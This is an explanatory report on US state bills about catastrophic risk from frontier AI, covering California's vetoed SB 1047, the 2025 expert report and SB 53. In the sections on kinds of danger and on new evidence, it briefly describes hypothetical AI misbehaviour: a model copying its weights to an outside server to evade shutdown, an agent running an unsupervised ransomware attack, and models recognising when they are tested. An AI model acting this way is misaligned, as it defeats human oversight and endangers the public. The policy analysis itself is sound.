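# The Debate in US States over Catastrophic Risks from Frontier AI, 2025 and After

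## What the states were debating, and where

In 2025, legislators in several US states considered bills on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). This is the risk that one of the most capable AI models contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures dozens of people or causes a billion dollars of damage. California and New York enacted such laws that year. Illinois approved one in 2026, and lawmakers in Michigan, Massachusetts and a few other states proposed their own.

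Most state legislation on AI regulates how businesses and public offices use AI systems on people, such as when an employer screens job applicants with software that may discriminate, or a company offers a chatbot as a substitute for a therapist. The catastrophic-risk bills instead impose duties on the few companies that build the largest models, regardless of how their customers use them.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

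The bills apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at the leading edge of capability. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, a news report of September 2025, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. "Leading edge" is too vague for a statute, so most drafters used a numerical measure, the amount of computation that goes into making the model.

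Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs come close to what they want. Every adjustment takes additions and multiplications, and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further training that shapes how the model behaves.

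The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Here it refers to a total number of operations, although commentators sometimes misread the abbreviation FLOPs as operations per second. A chip that carried out 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips running together without a pause would take about twelve days.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, calls training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, a useful proxy for capability because models with more of it tend to do better on benchmark tests. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a model will use before anyone can test the finished model, so SB 53 can cover a company from the moment it starts a training run that it intends to take past the law's compute threshold.

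The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which used it to identify frontier models. It remains the reference point for most of the state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The European Union's AI Act set the corresponding threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth as much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that, as of April 2025, two publicly available models were above 10^26 operations and roughly thirty were above 10^25.

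A fixed compute threshold does not stay selective for long, since the compute used for frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that, if that growth continued, 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above that threshold in Epoch AI's data, though the count covers only models whose compute outsiders could estimate.

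A more basic weakness of compute thresholds is that a model's danger may not track the compute used to train it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model with a reported cost of only $6 million (the work that led up to it seems to have cost far more), and some drafters responded with cost tests apparently aimed at models of that kind. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for another law. For the time being, it chose to spare small companies the heaviest duties in SB 53, which fall only on large frontier developers, those that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

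### Three kinds of danger

These bills cover only very large harms that happen in one of a few listed ways. The minimum is 50 or 100 casualties, depending on the text, or $1 billion in damage.

One route to catastrophe is AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a model might guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through growing and releasing a dangerous virus, correcting mistakes as an experienced virologist would. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve company policies, eleven of which list biological or chemical threats. It also quotes OpenAI's assessment that deep research, a system for long research tasks, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats before the company applied its safeguards.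 This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, a system from early 2025, and models have become considerably more capable since then.

The bills also cover cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. For example, an AI agent told to raise money might break into a hospital network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom while nobody supervises it. The oversight condition narrows the category considerably. On a plain reading of the California text, an attack falls outside it if a human hacker directs each step, however much the model helps. The technical threat became easier to believe in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of a model named Mythos, which, according to CSIS, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

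The last danger on the list is a model that escapes its developer's control. For example, a model in testing might copy its weights to a rented server outside the company and keep running there after the developer shut down the original. Legislators took up this danger later than the others. CSIS found weapons, crimes and cyberattacks in every state bill it compared, but loss of control first appeared in SB 53 and spread from there to the Illinois and Massachusetts bills and the final New York text. Only a minority of the twelve company policies that METR compared list loss of control, misalignment or self-replication as a separate threat. The California Legislature wrote of a "concern" that advanced systems could have such capabilities, which is a weaker claim than that they do.

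### The policy tools

Legislators had a fairly stable set of instruments to choose from. In rough order from lightest to heaviest, they are:

- Published frameworks. The developer writes and publishes a document on how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Some bills add a shorter transparency report with each new model, and a law is noticeably stricter if the developer must also obey its own framework.
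- Incident reports. The developer must tell a state office when something specified goes wrong, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. Deadlines in the state bills run from 72 hours to 15 days, and several bills shorten them to 24 hours when somebody's life is in immediate danger.
- Whistleblower protection. The employer may not silence or punish employees who report a serious danger to the authorities.
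- Audits. An outside body checks whether the developer does what its framework and the law require.
- Liability. The state changes the rules on who pays after a disaster. It can make developers easier to sue, or it can protect them from lawsuits if they meet set conditions.
- A ban on release. The developer may not put a model on the market if the model carries an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

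The middle of the order is debatable, because a careful and lucky company may pay nothing under a liability rule but must pay for an audit every year. The two ends are less so, and the outcomes followed the order closely. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. An earlier California bill included a "kill switch" requirement, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. No newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived it.

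### What companies had already promised

The largest developers had already said they would do much of what the lighter tools require. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

Sixteen companies made the promise together at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called the commitments a "world first". The signatories came from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. By February 2025 the UK government had added more names, bringing the total to twenty.

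The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If a company could not bring the risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, that promise is as strict as any measure on the legislators' list. But each company sets its own thresholds, may withhold commercially sensitive details, may change its approach if it explains the change in public, and cannot be fined for breaking its commitments.

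By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and three others had published none, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. Not every published policy contained the central pledge. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development, while Cohere's set neither. The policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and mid-2026, five of them from 2026.

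Outside graders were harsher. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities tied to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so readers may discount its grades, but anyone can check whether a company has reported such tests.

The California Legislature based its case for a statute on this record. It found that the major developers had made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. But a legal duty may fix in place a practice that companies are still revising as they learn. In CSIS's reading, industry prefers flexible frameworks for roughly this reason, because companies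 want to remain free to fit safety measures to their own products and business models.

### Why the states acted, and where the argument took place

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when the states took up the subject, and it still had not by June 2026. Biden's executive order had set federal policy on AI, but a president can undo an executive order without Congress, and the Trump administration shifted federal policy towards removing obstacles to AI development. Under the US constitution, states may legislate on public safety unless federal law displaces theirs, so they could regulate frontier models themselves. After the alarm over Mythos, the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June 2026 left participation to the companies.

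Legislative committees did much of the detailed work, hearing testimony and amending bills. Governors mattered at least as much, because they could veto a bill or bargain over its contents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had until the end of 2025 to decide on a bill the legislature had passed that June. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after vetoing a bill in 2024. The group's June 2025 report shaped the debate that followed. Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years but dropped the idea, and a presidential order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The dispute also entered election campaigns, as legislators who had written the bills ran for Congress and groups with a stake in AI policy spent money on races.

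So few people and groups took part that the same names recur in almost every setting. The legislators included Senator Scott Wiener in California and Assemblymember Alex Bores in New York. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Trade associations such as NetChoice (whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta) and the Software & Information Industry Association represented the wider industry. Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, appear in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, another analysis of SB 53. The academics included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a co-author of the California expert report. Both also helped to write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. CSIS attributes much of the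 similarity between state, European and voluntary rules to this overlap of people, and notes that the same philanthropies funded some of the civil society groups involved.

### How many bills there were

Counts of state AI bills in 2025 vary by a factor of five. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan body that serves state lawmakers, tracked 1,033. According to Governing, a magazine on state and local government, all fifty states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C. each introduced at least one. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, counted 210 bills in 42 states, which it analysed in *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025).

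The two bodies were counting different things. NCSL included bills on almost any subject that touches AI. The topic chart in NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) has bars for education, elections, housing, energy and child sexual abuse material, and the bars add up to more than 2,200, so many bills must appear under several headings. Gluck and colleagues wanted to know what companies might have to comply with. They left out bills that mention AI in passing, updates to criminal codes, and measures on subjects such as elections, housing and public education, but kept rules for government agencies where these would also bind private suppliers. In a supplement, Gluck and colleagues sorted NCSL's list by the same standard and found that 69.9% of the bills put no obligation on industry. (The underlying figures, 685 bills without an obligation and 295 with one, leave about fifty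 of the 1,033 unaccounted for.)

Bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9% of the 210 bills in the narrower count, or about six. The true share of catastrophic-risk bills may be somewhat higher, because Gluck and colleagues put another 5.4% under "AI Safety", a category for bills on safety testing, published protocols and whistleblowers. Around 9% of the 210 bills had passed by the time of the count, compared with two of the six or so frontier bills, one in California and one in New York.

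## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the expert report that followed

The 2025 bills grew out of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco took through both houses of the California Legislature in 2024. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters and opponents of the later bills drew most of their arguments from the debate over SB 1047, and several of those arguments depend on details of its text.

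### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million. Developers would calculate that cost from their reasonable estimate of average cloud prices when training began. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the computing threshold by regulation, but only the Legislature could change the cost threshold, apart from inflation adjustments.

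A second tier dealt with companies that take an existing covered model and train it further. A company that put at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million into such fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that followed. Below that line, the drafters meant the original developer to stay responsible for the altered copy, which they called a derivative. The drafting was loose here. Read literally, the definition took in fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy that somebody altered for $50,000 might have been neither a new model nor a derivative. (A court could still have held that it was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.)

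The bill's "critical harms" resembled those in the later laws, but the damage threshold was $500 million and the bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Several duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant promptly stopping the training run and every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described its tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general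 the full version on request.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. The developer also could not have used the model internally, for example to work on its own software, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

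Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *newsom vetoes sb 1047* that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This describes the protocol fairly but understates the release ban and the duty of reasonable care, which a company could have breached while following its own policy.

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The bill would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including events such as the theft of model weights that harmed nobody but demonstrably raised the risk of harm. The whistleblower protections would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers.

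The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of networked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it planned to use the machines for, and to be able to shut down the customer's run.

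The bill made the attorney general responsible for enforcement. If a violation caused death, injury, loss of property or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would face a penalty of up to 10% of the model's compute cost, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol could face a court order, but not this penalty.

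### How the bill changed during 2024

Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have created a regulator. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, described a Frontier Model Division that would accredit auditors, review companies' certifications, charge fees and adjust the compute thresholds. Developers would have certified their compliance under penalty of perjury.

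That month the committee also removed a provision that had drawn justified ridicule. The "limited duty exemption" let a developer escape most of the bill only if it showed, before training a model, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22.

Wiener made larger concessions in August. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that he dropped the Frontier Model Division after complaints about institutional overhead. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the other main changes, including civil instead of criminal penalties for false statements and the $10 million floor for fine-tuned models. Developers now owed "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The old wording required a developer to give positive grounds for believing its model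 was safe enough, whereas reasonable care, the familiar standard in negligence law, requires it to behave as a careful company would.

Anthropic had suggested many of the changes, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, and then gave the bill cautious support. It thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, but West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that it still found parts of the text "concerning or ambiguous to us". Matt Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) names OpenAI among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents. Opinion did not divide by party either. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman from California, criticized it as a threat to innovation.

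The regulator had been reduced to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose main job was to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance. In his veto message, Newsom nevertheless described the board as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". The phrase also appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and fits that version better.

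### Models or uses

The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The same model may write advertisements for one customer and explain virology to another, and its developer cannot foresee everything that users will do with it. The Chamber argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Newsom (2024) took a similar position in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

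This is a good argument about most of the harms that AI laws address. If an employer uses a model to reject job applicants, the danger comes from that use, and the employer knows far more about it than the developer does. A law on hiring software doesn't have to regulate the underlying model.

Catastrophic misuse, by contrast, may need no special deployment. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask for it through an ordinary chat window, so a regulator has no high-risk application to inspect. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. Only the developer can test the model and add safeguards before anyone else gains access.

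The complaint about basic functions also fits the bill's text poorly, because SB 1047 placed its duties on whoever trained the model, and on the model as a whole. A company that used a covered model to summarize emails would have had no duties under the bill unless it had trained or heavily fine-tuned the model itself. The Chamber's point about foresight is stronger, since a developer could have faced a lawsuit over a use it had never imagined. The August amendments partly addressed this by requiring only reasonable care, but nobody could predict what a court would consider reasonable in such a new field.

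### Open-weight models and start-ups

Open-weight models made the question of foresight harder. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The Chamber of Commerce feared that the shutdown duty and liability for other people's uses would discourage developers from releasing such models. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

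The committee found the second concern harder to dismiss. Leaked specifications, which it treated as roughly right, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of that training data. But under SB 1047, the original developer would have stayed responsible for an altered copy until somebody had fine-tuned it with almost a third as much compute as the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

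Reasonable care is a weaker standard than a guarantee of safety, but a careful developer that knows strangers can cheaply strip the safeguards from its weights may still have to conclude that it should not publish a truly dangerous model. The bill's supporters would have seen this as the law working as intended, while opponents saw a possible ban on the most capable open models. The amendments could not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how dangerous such models are and how much good they do.

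Critics and supporters also disagreed about the bill's effect on start-ups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that it would favour the largest existing models and those built on them, leaving fewer new competitors. Wiener replied that the duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most start-ups. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, added that the state would help academics and small companies compete, referring to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. However, under the final text, even planning the cluster depended on funding in a later budget.

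Wiener was right about direct compliance costs. But his reply does not address the harm to a start-up that builds its product on a large open model if the model's developer decides that releasing the next version is too risky.

### Whether there was enough evidence

The committee said the bill targeted models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist", so nobody could point to harm that one had done. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

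It relied instead on warnings. A one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. The signatures show that informed people, including some who stood to lose from regulation, took the danger seriously, but not how likely the danger is or whether the measures in SB 1047 would reduce it.

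The committee's stronger argument was that risk assessments of this kind would add little cost, since they largely matched what developers claimed to do already. The state could require them while it waited to find out whether the danger was real. The trade associations disagreed. They expected vague and perhaps technically infeasible requirements, harsh penalties and high compliance costs, so the dispute over evidence was partly about what the bill would cost.

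### Newsom's veto and the compute threshold

Newsom conceded much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he wanted such a law to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

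His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous.

Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger. A model built for one scientific task can need far less compute than a general chatbot, and DeepSeek released its cheap R1 less than four months after the veto. But if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to regulate the dangerous small ones too. Newsom did not propose this, and it would have brought start-ups and university laboratories under the rules he feared would curtail innovation.

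He could have answered that the state should sort models by tested danger instead of size. But test results come only after training, while the compute budget is known beforehand, and SB 1047 required security measures and a shutdown capability from the beginning. For those early duties, no better measure than size was available. The case for using size is weaker for audits and the ban on release, which applied once there was a model to test. A bill could have used compute to decide who must run the tests, then imposed further duties based on the results.

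Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" is harder to assess. He cited no evidence that a partial law would make people complacent, and any safety law leaves some dangers out. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold may have mattered less to him than he suggested in his veto message. A crude threshold is also easier to accept when the duties attached to it are light, because if the law wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork but can still release it.

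### The expert group and its historical cases

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that academics would analyse the risks and capabilities of leading models. He asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, collected more than sixty comments and released the final version on 17 June. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers.

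*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It set out principles for legislators, many of them drawn from the history of other technologies because AI's own record was too short.

Their first case is the internet. Its designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another, and by the 1970s researchers were warning about its weak security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then they were much harder to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to build in safety may not last.

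The other two main cases are about companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they publicly stressed the uncertainty. Regulators had to settle for a one-line warning on cigarette packets in 1966, and much of the evidence came out through litigation that ended in a settlement worth more than $200 billion. Oil companies made accurate projections of global warming between the 1960s and the 1980s, but publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues think both cases show why the public needs companies to make disclosures that outsiders can check.

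Three shorter cases are more favorable to regulation. Pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt requirements made products safer without destroying the industries concerned. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

A weakness of this method is that all three main cases come from technologies whose dangers proved real, so they are little help in judging how often early alarms are false. A fuller comparison would have included a technology that regulators restricted too early or for no good reason. Tobacco is also an imperfect parallel, because doctors already had sick patients and companies were hiding evidence. But much of the relevant evidence about a model that might escape human control does not exist. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy acknowledges part of this, stating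 that it does not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers and that no two cases are entirely alike.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bommasani and colleagues use this history to support a more general argument in response to Newsom's demand for evidence. They take the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by Bengio. Legislators who act early may pass measures that are useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, a sudden advance in capabilities may leave no time to respond. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the passage in a later analysis when it looked back at SB 1047.

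Bommasani and colleagues respond first by broadening what counts as evidence to include theory, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. Other fields already accept such evidence. For example, experts can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause enormous harm without watching one explode. Second, Bommasani and colleagues recommend laws that produce evidence. If a state requires companies to disclose test results and report accidents, it learns whether stricter rules are necessary, and it loses relatively little if they are not.

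This only partly resolves the dilemma. Disclosure and incident reports help most when danger grows gradually, with warning signs. If the first serious accident is itself the catastrophe, an incident report comes too late, and supporters of a release ban had that possibility in mind.

The report also described what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Researchers had found signs that models could often tell when they were being tested. If so, tests may understate what models would do in ordinary use.

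Most of these findings came from the companies themselves, so they are hard to dismiss as activists' alarm, but outsiders could not fully check them. None documented a catastrophe or anything close to one, and the report classed the evidence on biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as "unclear but growing". It advised legislators to ask about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

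### What the report recommended

Bommasani and colleagues named five subjects on which companies told the public too little: where they get their training data, how they manage risks, how they protect model weights, how they test before release, and how people use their models afterwards. They relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers. The developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models in use. Bommasani and colleagues thought companies could disclose much more at little cost, since they already had most of the information for internal purposes. They also warned that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits disclosure rules. Courts are more likely to uphold a rule that requires plain facts and does not overburden the company.

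Because companies can present their own results selectively, the report called for outsiders to test models as well, under the motto "trust but verify". Many companies' terms of service prohibited the necessary research, and a researcher who exposed a flaw risked losing access or facing legal action. The report proposed a safe harbour, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, similar to what some security researchers already have. It also discussed audits favourably, but did not draft an audit requirement like the one in SB 1047.

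Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of dangers. They also asked whether to protect contractors, which would strengthen accountability but require companies to set up more reporting channels.

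The expert report proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It recommended that the state start with a narrow list of events and extend it as it learns, because broad definitions in other fields had produced more reports than agencies could use. A reporting system would also cost the state money. The federal system for cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

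The advice on thresholds is the most relevant to the dispute over SB 1047. A law can determine which developers it covers by the size of the company, the cost of the model, its performance in tests or its effects on the public. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to start from the law's purpose. Test results are a natural basis for a law meant to prevent misuse, while revenue or headcount may suit one meant to protect start-ups. They then considered when each quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

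Compute does well on the first two questions but predicts risk poorly. A count of training operations also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions, which developers had begun to increase to improve their models. The report concluded that compute should not be the only criterion and might work best as an easily measured first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. This supports both Newsom's objection that size alone is inadequate and the view of the bill's supporters that a law needs some measure that works before testing. Bommasani and colleagues added that regulators should be able to replace the measure itself when it stops being useful, whereas SB 1047 would have let them change only the number of operations.

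### Criticism of the report, and what became law

The working group summarized the comments on its draft without naming the commenters. Some objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil, because AI companies had voluntarily published safety reports and opened their models to outside testing. Others pointed to the costs of disclosure, the difficulty of running an incident database in a single state, and the shortage of qualified evaluators with agreed standards. A few doubted that California could meaningfully oversee the industry.

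Other commenters objected that disclosure is not enough. They asked how publication would lead to accountability, and the report itself cites scholars who fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. Several wanted precise definitions of an incident or a harm where the draft had offered general guidance. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds agreed that they have serious flaws, but some considered them necessary while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. The final version strengthened the warning against relying on compute alone and added paragraphs on new evidence of danger.

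Much of the advice became law within months. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. It also accepts incident reports from the public, which is close to the mixed system that Bommasani and colleagues had proposed. It omits SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and customer checks, and it does not require audits or give outside researchers a safe harbour. Illinois was the first of the three states to enact an audit requirement, in SB 315 the following year.

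The Legislature only partly followed the advice on thresholds. SB 53 does not rely on compute alone, because its heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. But Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek as a small developer whose model could matter a great deal. The revenue test spares start-ups, as Wiener had promised in 2024, but it leaves open part of the gap that Newsom cited as a reason for his veto.

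## California's SB 53, the first law on catastrophic AI risk

Senator Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law, called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law on catastrophic risk from AI. The largest companies must publish how they handle catastrophic risk and follow what they publish, and every frontier developer must report certain accidents to the state.

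### How the bill grew and then shrank

In its first months the bill covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0, but that vote took place before the bill had most of its present duties. Wiener drew on the expert report to turn it into a transparency bill in July, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved the new version 10 to 0.

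According to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the July version would have required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days. The late start would have given auditors more than four years to develop the shared standards that commenters on the expert report had found lacking.

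Legislators removed the audit requirement over the summer, then made larger changes to the bill on 5 September after negotiations with the governor's administration. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the rewritten bill, lists the concessions to opponents. The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general could no longer issue regulations changing which developers the law covers. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

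The September text was stricter in one respect. It required frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish a short report with each new model, whereas the July version's transparency duties applied only to large developers.

Because the changes were extensive, the bill went back on 11 September to the privacy committee, which approved it 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7 the next day (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

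### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the law depends on one definition. In the enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that arises when a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model. The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

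- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

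The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is also available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connected this part of the bill with the expert report's advice on marginal risk. A search engine may lead somebody to a list of deadly pathogens, while a model could combine scattered information and guide that person through making one.

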